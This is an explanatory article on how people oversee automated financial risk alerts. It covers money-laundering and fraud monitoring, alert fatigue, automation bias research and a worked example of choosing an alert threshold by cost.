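# Human oversight of automated risk alerts in finance: alert fatigue, over-reliance and the setting of thresholds

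## From risk score to alert to human decision

A risk alert in finance is a notification that a score has passed a set limit or a rule has been triggered, and that a person should look into it or at least know about it. Banks raise alerts on transfers that may be money laundering and on card payments that may be fraud. Trading firms raise them on orders of unusual size, lenders raise them on loan applications that look likely to end in default, and brokers send them to customers' phones when a share price moves. Software monitors the activity because staff could not read every transaction, and a person makes the decision. How well this works depends on the software and on how a long run of alerts affects the person who receives them. Some people stop taking the alerts seriously, and some, sometimes the same people, trust the software more than they should.

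Central banks have surveyed how many financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI), but mostly without separating alerts from other uses. The latest UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), drew 196 responses. Of those firms, 86% reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Part of the rise may come from changes in who answered and what the questions covered. People still make most of the decisions. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

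*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong increase in euro area banks' AI use cases between 2023 and 2024, including credit scoring and fraud detection. The European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for fraud detection. According to the ECB (2025), those ten were about 26% of the significant institutions (the larger banks, which it supervises directly) that reported such use in production. If this reading of the percentage is right, roughly 38 large banks were using AI for fraud detection, and the same calculation gives about 15 for credit scoring. The number of firms that send alerts to their staff is probably higher, because these surveys count only AI, and a bank can raise alerts without it, for example when a transfer exceeds a fixed sum.

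### A suspicious transfer, step by step

Take a customer of a US bank whose account normally receives wages and little else. Over two weeks the customer pays in $3,000 in cash ten times, then wires nearly all of it abroad. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and criminals often split their cash into smaller sums to stay below that line, a practice called structuring. What happens next depends on the bank, but US examiners work from a common description of the process, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. (The FFIEC is the council through which US banking regulators set common examination standards; the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.)

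The transfer first passes through transaction monitoring, the automated scanning of customers' transactions for signs of money laundering or other crime. Suppose the bank has a single rule for cash, which raises an alert when a customer's deposits in one day exceed $10,000. Our customer, whose daily deposits stay within that limit, never triggers it. The FFIEC uses this gap to explain why banks should review their filters before using them. A better rule would raise an alert when smaller deposits reach a total of $30,000 over, say, 15 days. A scoring model would instead give the account a score, and the system would raise an alert if the score reached a set threshold. In either case, the first human decision is the bank's choice of limit, made before the customer has done anything. The FFIEC expects the compliance officer or senior management to approve changes to that limit.

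The alert now joins a queue, and an analyst opens it for a first review. The analyst checks whether the unusual activity has an ordinary explanation, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house, and closes the alert if it does. *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019), by the consulting firm PwC, describes a standard process in which the bank then treats the alert as a false positive and does no further work on it, apart from any quality checks on its analysts. PwC criticizes this stage because alerts often go straight into the queue, first in, first out, analysts switch between systems to collect basic facts, and managers measure analysts by how many alerts they clear.

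If the explanation does not hold up, an investigator takes over. In a small bank this may be the same employee, while a large bank may have a department for each step. The investigator compares the deposits with what the bank learned about the customer when it opened the account, reviews the account's history and searches outside sources such as the news. The investigator then writes up the case, ending with a recommendation to the person or committee that makes the final decision.

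That person or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US bank must send to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when it suspects crime. Law enforcement, not the bank, is responsible for proving that a crime took place. The FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

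A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when the bank, having reviewed the activity, knows or has reason to suspect that it meets the legal definition of suspicious, not when the alert is generated. An alert can therefore go unread without the filing period starting, although the FFIEC expects banks to finish the review in a "reasonable period of time". A closed alert may also leave little record. The FFIEC advises banks to record why they decided not to file, but the law does not require this, according to KPMG's summary of answers that US regulators published in October 2025.

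The steps from risk score to human decision do not necessarily stop the transfer. Some monitoring uses daily reports and some uses reports covering a rolling 30 days, so the money may be gone long before an analyst reads the alert.

### Where other alerts take a different path

A card payment leaves much less time, because the bank can still refuse it. Deng (2026), in the preprint *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the usual arrangement as two thresholds on one score. The bank approves payments at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends only the ambiguous ones in between to an analyst. A bank will usually want separate limits on fraud among the approved payments and on honest customers among the blocked ones. It often learns which payments were fraudulent only later, through disputes and investigations.

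Before a trading order goes to the exchange, the firm's software checks its size, value and price against limits the firm has set, which are typically fixed rules. An order that breaches a limit triggers either a soft block, which is a warning the user can override, or a hard block, which stops the order and cannot be overridden. There is usually no queue or analyst, so the trader who has just typed the order and wants it to go through is the one who reads the warning.

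A lender's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. The lender may automatically approve strong applications, refuse weak ones and refer the rest to a loan officer, who sees both the applicant's file and the score. It can take years to find out whether an approval was right, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have known outcomes, a problem statisticians call selective labels. The same problem arises in fraud and money-laundering work when a bank investigates only the cases that raised an alert.

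A notification on an investor's phone is the loosest example of an alert. The broker's app sends one when, for example, a share price moves by more than a set percentage in a day. The recipient is a customer with no duty to review it. Nobody else reads the alert, the customer's reasoning isn't recorded, and the broker may earn money from any trade that follows.

### Rules, scores and what a score means

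A fixed rule gives a yes or no based on a condition set in advance, such as whether deposits exceeded $30,000 in 15 days. The analyst can see why the rule flagged a case, but anyone who learns the rule can stay just under the limit. A machine-learning score comes from a model fitted to past cases and combines many features, such as amounts, timing, counterparties and the customer's habits. The score can be high even when no single feature exceeds a limit.

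The FFIEC makes a similar but looser distinction between rule-based systems and "intelligent" ones, which adapt to an account's history or compare it with those of similar customers. It also gives an example of how history can mislead. A check-cashing business would be expected to withdraw large sums of currency, because it pays out cash for checks. One that has always deposited large sums instead would look normal compared with its own history but unusual compared with other check-cashing businesses.

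Both kinds of system end in a threshold, but a score lets the bank raise or lower the threshold and review the highest-scoring cases first. For that purpose, the score only has to rank cases so that those with higher scores turn out to be risky more often than those with lower ones. Calling the score a calibrated probability is a much stronger claim. It means that about 8% of all transfers with a score of 0.08 really are risky, and likewise at every other value. A model can rank very well and be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score leaves the order unchanged, but the original and halved scores can't both be correct probabilities. An analyst who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of crime is assuming calibration, which someone would need to have checked on recent cases.

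Even a calibrated score estimates only how likely a case is to be bad, not how much money is at stake, which is why Deng measures the fraudulent share of approved value as well as the fraudulent share of approved payments. The score also depends on what the developer counted as a bad case. If the training data mark a transfer as risky whenever an analyst reported it, the model predicts which transfers analysts report, and it will miss the kinds of risk they miss.

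Deng also points out that a bank automatically approves low-scoring payments before anyone knows how they will turn out. Today's approved payments could all be honest or all be fraudulent, and the scores and past outcomes would be the same in either case. No calculation on that information can therefore guarantee that the current risk is low, so the bank has to add an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Deng recommends that the bank state this assumption openly and keep checking a random sample of the payments it approves or blocks automatically. It is unlikely that all the approved payments are fraudulent, but the proof shows only that the reason for thinking so has to come from something other than the score.

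### Four outcomes and three rates

If the truth about a case eventually comes out, there are four possibilities, depending on whether the system raised an alert and whether there was a real problem.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Case is truly risky | True alert | Missed case |
| Case is harmless | False alert (false positive) | Correct silence |

Three rates follow from this table, and people often confuse them. The detection rate is the share of truly risky cases that trigger an alert, or true alerts divided by the sum of true alerts and missed cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, or false alerts divided by the sum of false alerts and correct silences. Precision is the share of all alerts, true and false, that are true.

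An analyst working through a queue of alerts sees the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that point to real risk. The analyst does not see the harmless transfers that the system correctly left unflagged, and cannot tell how many risky ones it missed. Because risky transfers are rare and harmless ones are very common, a system can have a tiny false-alarm rate and still fill the queue almost entirely with false alerts.

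The best-known statistic in this field, that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, is also a measure of precision. It appears mostly on the websites of companies that sell monitoring software, and it is unclear whether a primary study supports it. PwC writes that "many" of the alerts in banks' backlogs are false positives but gives no percentage. Even a careful count would include analysts' mistakes, because in the process PwC describes, an alert becomes a false positive when an analyst judges it not suspicious. If tired analysts began to dismiss true alerts, the measured share of false alerts would rise. Even if a precision of 5 to 10% were correct, the false-alarm rate and the number of missed cases would remain unknown.

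### Alert fatigue, automation bias and over-reliance

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention or care people give to alerts because they have received many, most of them false or repeated. Suppose an analyst has closed forty alerts this month on transfers by the same payroll company, all of them harmless. The forty-first alert involves an account the company has never paid before. The analyst closes it after reading only the heading, and the bank misses a case that the system had correctly flagged.

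Understaffing can also lead to careless clearing, even without fatigue. In its 2012 penalty against HSBC Bank USA, quoted in training slides by CliftonLarsonAllen (2018), FinCEN found thousands of unprocessed alerts and staff who "often cleared alerts without adequate review". It also described the department as severely understaffed. People who have no time will skim alerts even if they trust every one. Hiring more staff would help them, but it might not help people who have stopped trusting the alerts.

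Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an analyst sees that the model has given an alert a low score and skips the account history. If the score is right, skipping it saves ten minutes and does no harm, which is one reason the habit is hard for analysts to notice in themselves.

A habit of accepting the system's output becomes over-reliance when the output is wrong and the person could have found the mistake. The mistake may be a wrong alert, as when a loan officer rejects a sound applicant because the model marked the application as high-risk, without opening the bank statements that would have shown the applicant was sound. It may also be a missing alert, as when a trader types one zero too many, sees no warning, and takes this as confirmation that the order size is right.

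Alert fatigue leads people to dismiss true alerts, while over-reliance leads them to accept false ones or to wrongly assume that an account without alerts is safe. One analyst can easily do both. In the morning, she might close a batch of alerts almost unread because the rule that generated them has a bad record. In the afternoon, when a colleague asks about another customer, she might reply that the account must be fine because it has no alerts. Raising the threshold would spare her some of the false alerts, but it would also leave more risky accounts unflagged.

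## What false alarms and reliable automation do to attention: the experiments

Psychologists have run experiments on ignored alarms for more than forty years, mostly with students and tasks borrowed from aviation or factory control. These tasks are very different from banking, but the experimenter knows which alarms are true, something a bank often never learns, and can change the share of true alarms while keeping everything else the same. Researchers in this field usually call an alert an alarm and its precision the positive predictive value.

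### When most alarms are false

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In the basic procedure, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), he warned people that a shock was coming, cancelled it, and then warned them again. They showed less fear the second time, which became known as the cry-wolf effect. Heart rate was one measure of such fear. In 1971, Hess and Breznitz recorded it in 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid.

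Breznitz treated fear and protective action separately, because a person can feel calmer and still take precautions. For an analyst with a queue of alerts, the action is what matters. In one version of the experiment, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so right after the first warning.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a behavior psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed the response rate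 modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported a similar split.

Probability matching is a poor strategy, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. If 25% of alarms are true, nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missing a problem is far worse than responding to a false alarm, answering every alarm is best. Answering a random quarter is never better than the better of these two strategies, ignoring every alarm or answering every alarm.

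Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*. The four surveys it draws on, covering 4,162 people in the Southeast, showed no link between a county's actual share of false warnings and whether its residents took shelter. But Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says people act less on warnings of hazards with many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn, whose work is reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), gave participants a decision aid that advised them when to salt icy roads. A high rate of false alarms reduced compliance, but cutting the rate slightly made no clear difference.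 Telling people the probability of freezing helped more.

### When people can check the alarm

In most of these experiments, people could only guess whether an alarm was true, whereas a bank analyst can check by opening the account history. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, that tested how much being able to check matters.

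The students played operators in a chemical plant. Roughly six containers a minute passed a control station, and for each one a system showed a green light if the product seemed fine or a red light if it seemed faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to do sums to keep the plant supplied with chemicals. They earned two points for each correct decision on a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had sent back a good container or passed a faulty one.

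The alarm system had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% throughout. The experimenters varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which moved precision, the share of alarms that were true, from 10% to 90%. If 53 of 1,000 containers are faulty, the system raises about 42 true alarms and 379 false ones, so 10% are true. If 818 are faulty, it raises about 654 true alarms and 73 false ones, so 90% are true. If a bank installs the same software in two branches, and one has far more crime among its customers, staff can therefore come to trust the alerts in that branch and ignore them in the other.

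| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Response when only 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | They acted on about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | They checked nearly all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | They still checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | They ignored most alarms |

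In the first experiment, 35 students worked with alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alarms, sixteen answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The experimenters had told everyone the system's true record beforehand, so the students who ignored alarms knew how unreliable the alarms were. Without a way to check the alarms, students earned the most points by ignoring unreliable ones.

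The option to check nearly eliminated this behavior. When only 10% of alarms were true, nobody in the second experiment ignored 90% or more of them, and the students made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When 70% were true, that fell to 82%, because students accepted more of the alarms without checking. Checking also took time, so students in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true completed about 60 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

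Making each check slower had little effect, but adding another task had a large one. In the fourth experiment, three of the twelve students in the 10% group ignored more than 90% of the alarms, even though they could have checked them. Manzey and colleagues conclude that easy checking combined with a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect. This is encouraging for banks, but the students had a large advantage over bank analysts because a check always revealed the truth about the container. An analyst who reads an account history often still can't tell whether a transfer is a family loan or laundered money, and another hour of reading may not settle it.

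### The alarm and the silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent, on the assumption that all is well. In a bank, an analyst who investigates an alert is complying, and one who declares an account safe because it has no alerts is relying. Both can be sensible. The term "over-reliance" covers mistakes of both kinds.

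Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, showed that a computer that is usually correct can lead people to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the experiment, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the instruments and told them when to respond, and the others had only the instruments. The instruments were always correct, and the computer was correct most of the time. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

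Researchers call a missed event an omission error and a wrongly followed instruction a commission error. Comparing people who have an automated aid with people who don't shows that the missed events were easy to notice for anyone who was looking. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, which describes such a comparison, also reports that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. A bank that judges its software on ordinary days would see this benefit, but it would see the omission errors only if it looked for cases the software had missed.

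The threshold affects both compliance and reliance. If a bank raises it, cases that used to score just high enough no longer produce alerts. Most of those cases were harmless, so precision usually rises and the analyst has better reason to take each remaining alert seriously. But a few were risky, so an account without alerts is slightly less likely to be safe, and the analyst has slightly less reason to relax. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effects.

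People can adjust to both changes if they know about them. In the second chemical-plant experiment, students checked almost none of the green lights when 98% of them were correct, and about 40% when 93% were correct. When they also had another task to do, they checked only about 9% at the lower accuracy. The students had seen a table of the system's misses and had practiced with a buzzer that sounded at each mistake. A bank analyst gets neither, so a higher threshold may make her trust the system's alerts more without making her any warier of the cases it doesn't flag.

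Meyer expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), with 32 students who tracked a moving target while an aid helped them monitor a system for failures. The aid tended to raise false alarms for some students and to miss failures for others. Misses mainly reduced reliance, as Meyer had predicted, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. One likely reason is that people may not notice a missed failure, whereas a false alarm interrupts them to check something harmless, and they then lose trust in the whole system.

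Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Students whose alarms were mostly false relied on the green lights just as much as the others did. The researchers acknowledge that they had not designed their experiments to detect it. Results from other studies are mixed, and *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) returned to the question with a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions. If Dixon and colleagues are right, a bank that floods its analysts with false alerts will also make them less sure that unflagged accounts are safe. This would be useful only if the analysts searched those accounts on their own, and a crowded queue leaves them no time to do so.

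### Aids that are worse than none

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an automated aid's reliability to people's performance. On that line, the aid's benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people with the aid did worse on average than people without one, especially when they were busy. They apparently kept depending on the aid when they would have done better to rely on their own eyes.

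Consultants and software vendors could easily misapply this figure by confusing reliability with precision. Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including the harmless cases on which it correctly raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, and in a bank it can be far lower. If 100 of 100,000 transfers are risky, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% raises 80 true alerts and 1,998 false ones. It is right about 97,982 transfers, or 98% of the total, but only 4% of its alerts are true. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of the transfers.

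So neither an overall reliability above 70% nor a share of true alerts below 70% settles whether a bank's monitoring is good enough. Precision and overall reliability also differed in the chemical-plant system, though by less. The students' behavior followed the system's precision, which ranged from 10% to 90%, while its overall reliability, worked out from the published rates, ranged only from about 61% to 76%.

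Comparing an aid with no aid also means something different in a bank. People in the laboratory could still watch the dials without the aid, but a bank without transaction monitoring would not have staff reading every transfer. It is more useful to compare the monitoring system with a different threshold, a simpler rule, or the same analysts reading a random sample of accounts.

### Rare targets

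Low precision also makes people miss more of the real cases, even when they are rested and take every case seriously. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who almost always find nothing give up the search sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

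Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also appears among professionals with every reason to care about a miss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

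An analyst's queue at 4% precision resembles the practice more than the special session. The analogy is limited because finding a shape in a picture takes seconds, while reviewing an account means comparing records and explanations. But an analyst also has to decide when to stop looking, and one who has found an innocent explanation in each of the last fifty cases may settle for the first one that fits the next. Precision therefore matters for the quality of each review as well as for the number of hours the bank pays for.

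### Hospitals and security teams

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, reminds them of overdue tests, and records whether they accept the advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) uses three and a half years of these records from 112 primary care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

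Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. Workload, measured by the numbers of patients and visits, made no detectable difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians simply grew numb to them.

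The study was observational, so clinicians who received many repeated reminders may have differed from others in ways the records don't show. A doctor may also be right to decline a reminder, for instance because the patient has already refused the test twice. Still, the results point to a problem with repeated alerts that could also arise in a bank. An analyst learns very little from a fifth alert about the same payroll company, even if her queue that day is short.

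Computer-security analysts do work that is closer to transaction monitoring. In a security operations center, they go through a queue of alerts from software that monitors an organization's network, looking for the few that come from a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the subject. It cites measurements from one large center in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. To cope, some analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, some skim the queue by severity, and some rely on the tool's severity score instead of their own judgment. An attacker who keeps to low-severity activity can exploit all three habits.

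Much of the evidence on how these analysts think is self-reported. For *99% False Positives* (2022), for example, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security staff. Many of the alerts that staff called false had correctly detected an unusual event with a legitimate explanation. A money-laundering alert on a customer who has just sold a house is false in the same sense.

Researchers have studied remedies extensively but have tested few of them at work. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies by the quality of their evidence and placed only a few in the top tier, which is for tests in real operations. Most relied on public datasets or simulations. Simulations may leave out the analyst, which is one reason to be cautious about them. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compare three ways of displaying a model's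 confidence, but their "analysts" are fixed rules, such as one that escalates any alert scoring 0.7 or more. Their results show what would happen if people followed those rules. They propose a study with real people as a next step.

### Why people ignore alerts

An ignored alert has at least three possible explanations, and managers often call all of them fatigue. The analyst may have grown tired and less attentive over her shift. She may have learned to distrust the system after many false alerts, and may continue to distrust it even if it improves. Or she may be responding reasonably to low precision by spending her limited time where it is most likely to be useful.

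Common definitions of alert fatigue combine different problems. Ndichu and colleagues write that it emerges when any of three measures exceeds a local limit: the share of alerts nobody decides on, the rate at which harmless activity ends up labeled malicious, or the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The first can exceed its limit because the team is too small, even if every analyst is alert and careful. Only the decline in accuracy comes close to measuring tiredness.

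The explanations predict different patterns, which a bank could look for in its own records.

| Explanation | After a rest | After precision improves and staff know it | Alert types with a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Care returns | Late-shift lapses continue | Analysts neglect these too |
| Learned distrust | Little changes | Care returns slowly, with new experience | Analysts may neglect these too, if the same system raises them |
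| Reasonable response | Little changes | Care returns quickly | Analysts keep reading these carefully |

An experiment would be a better test. A bank could mix old cases with known outcomes into the live queue without marking them, and randomly vary the precision and length of each analyst's queue and the timing of breaks. Partway through, it could improve the precision and tell only half of the analysts. If the informed half changed their behavior at once and the others changed slowly, that would suggest that analysts were responding to what they believed about precision. If neither group changed until after a break, tiredness would be the better explanation.

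The evidence leans toward the view that people respond reasonably to alarms, with some important exceptions. Most of the chemical-plant sessions lasted less than half an hour, so tiredness can explain little of what happened in them. Students ignored alarms when they could not check them or were too busy to, but otherwise they checked even those that were 90% likely to be false, so they had not given up on the system. Ancker's clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time. But the many students who matched probabilities lost points for no benefit, and the studies of rare targets show misses that nobody would choose. These experiments did not test people at the end of a full working day, when tiredness may still matter.

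A response to an alert can be reasonable for the analyst but bad for the bank. Chowdhury and Tanvir use a standard formula, under which an alert is worth escalating if the probability that it is true is at least the cost of a wasted escalation divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a wasted escalation, the cutoff is one eleventh, or about 9%. An alert with a 4% chance of being true is worth reviewing only if a miss costs at least 24 times as much as the review. A miss may well cost that much for a bank facing a large fine. But if the analyst's manager counts how many alerts she clears, a slow review lowers her count today, while she may never face consequences for a missed case. Measuring her work differently could change that calculation, whereas more training or rest would not.

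### From students to paid analysts

Students in a simulator differ from bank analysts in ways that can have opposite effects on their decisions. They see an alarm every few seconds and finish within an hour, while an analyst may do the same work for years. They often learn from feedback how good the system is, which an analyst rarely does. They earn a few euros more for good decisions and face no consequences afterward. An analyst has targets to meet, which encourage her to close cases quickly, but she may also fear blame for a missed crime, which encourages her to escalate cases that don't deserve it. Which pressure is stronger is hard to predict and probably differs between banks.

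Expertise alone does not seem to protect people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed, and the pilots made both omission and commission errors. Telling some of them that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may reflect the kind of person who feels accountable, so it doesn't show that a bank could produce the same care by issuing a policy. In a later experiment (2000), students made fewer errors when Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. What people are accountable for seems to matter, so this result may not apply to an analyst who is accountable for speed.

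The direction of the main effects has therefore held up reasonably well outside student laboratories, but their size is much less certain. Students in the flight simulator missed about 41% of the events the computer failed to announce, and people in the baggage task missed 30% of the rarest tools, but neither figure is an estimate of how many laundering cases analysts miss.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a controlled study of money-laundering analysts that varies the precision of their alerts. The participants in the experiments above were students, pilots, doctors and members of the public. Experiments with fraud analysts and loan officers mostly test how people use a model's score on a single case, and experiments with investors study customers who have no duty to review anything. A bank may have run such a study without publishing it. For outside researchers, getting the data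 is harder than designing the study, because suspicious activity reports are confidential and the study would need past cases whose true outcomes are known.

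## Choosing an alert threshold: a worked example

Experimenters can set the share of true alarms directly, whereas a bank changes it by moving its alert threshold, which also determines how many analysts it needs. A hypothetical bank uses software that scores 1,000,000 accounts a month, of which 1,000 are truly suspicious. The bank is choosing between two thresholds for this score. Threshold A is lower and catches more of the suspicious accounts.

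| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| True alerts | 800 | 600 |
| False alerts | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| All alerts | 20,780 | 5,595 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| Review hours, at 30 minutes an alert | 10,390 | 2,798 |
| Analysts, at 120 working hours a month | about 87 | about 23 |

Most alerts are false under both thresholds because so few accounts are suspicious. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalizing this problem in detecting attacks on computer networks.

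### What the extra alerts buy

To judge whether A's precision of 3.8% is tolerable, a manager needs to compare A with B, which already finds 600 of the 800 cases. Moving from B to A adds 15,185 alerts, of which 200, or 1.3%, are true. The bank would hire more than 60 analysts to find those 200 cases, and each case would take 76 reviews and 38 hours of work.

The average precision at A combines the extra alerts, which are less often true, with those that B also raises, so it makes the extra work look about three times as productive as it is. The bank should base its decision on the marginal figure, 1.3%, because the extra money pays only for the extra alerts. That figure is itself an average over the band between the two thresholds. If the score ranks accounts well, alerts near the top of the band are true more often than those near the bottom, and the best threshold may lie between A and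 B.

### The cost rule

Whether 1.3% is good enough depends on what a review costs and what it achieves. The general principle is to take the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

Let p be the probability that an account is truly suspicious, and L the loss the bank avoids by recognizing a suspicious account. If nobody reviews the account, the expected loss is pL. A review costs c in staff time, whatever the analyst finds. The analyst recognizes a true case with probability r, so a loss of p(1 − r)L remains even after the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if c + p(1 − r)L is no more than pL, which simplifies to

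p ≥ c / (rL).

The formula that Chowdhury and Tanvir use gives nearly the same answer when p is small. It counts only the cost of wasted escalations, whereas here the bank pays for every review.

Suppose a review costs $40 and analysts recognize 80% of true cases. If L is $5,000, the cutoff is 1%, and the extra alerts under A are worth reading on average. If L is $2,000, the cutoff rises to 2.5% and they are not. At that value, A would still save more than it costs, avoiding $1.28 million in losses for $831,000 of reviews, but B would avoid $960,000 for $224,000 and leave the bank about $287,000 better off than A. The two thresholds yield the same net savings when L is about $3,800.

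### When more alerts make reviews worse

So far r has been the same under both thresholds. Suppose instead that analysts recognize 70% of the true cases flagged under A and 95% under B. These values are assumptions, not measurements. Analysts would then recognize 560 cases under A and 570 under B. Under A, they would find 140 of the 200 extra true cases but miss 150 more of the 600 that both thresholds flag. The bank would pay for more than 60 additional analysts and find ten fewer cases, which no value of L could justify. The result depends on the size of the assumed gap. If the rate under B stays at 95%, analysts find more cases under A when they recognize more than about 71% of the true cases it flags.

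*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy falls as they work. It cites a study of mammogram readers whose cancer detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. This supports letting r vary, but it is little help in choosing between A and B, because if the bank hires 87 analysts for A, each reads about 240 alerts a month, the same as under B.

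Lower precision could reduce r even with full staffing. In the baggage-screening experiment, participants missed 16% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of pictures, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. If analysts missed true cases at those rates under B and A respectively, A would still yield more recognized cases, 560 compared with 504. If the bank switched to A without hiring anyone, r could plausibly fall much further, because its 23 analysts would have about eight minutes for each alert instead of 30.

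### Putting a price on missed laundering

A bank estimating L for card fraud can start with the amount of the payment, but it has no such starting point for money laundering. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that laundering has no direct victims, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud, and that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. It cites an estimate by United Nations officials that laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy, but a bank can't use that total to work out the harm from one missed account. The bank also has to decide whether to count only its own losses, such as fines, or also the harm from the crimes that laundered money pays for, which falls mostly on other people.

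The benefit of recognizing a case is just as uncertain. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) studied 148 claims that Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, had refused to pay and reported for suspected laundering. They found no money laundering prosecutions for any of them in public court records. The reports may have helped the authorities in other ways, but the insurer receives no systematic feedback on whether they did.

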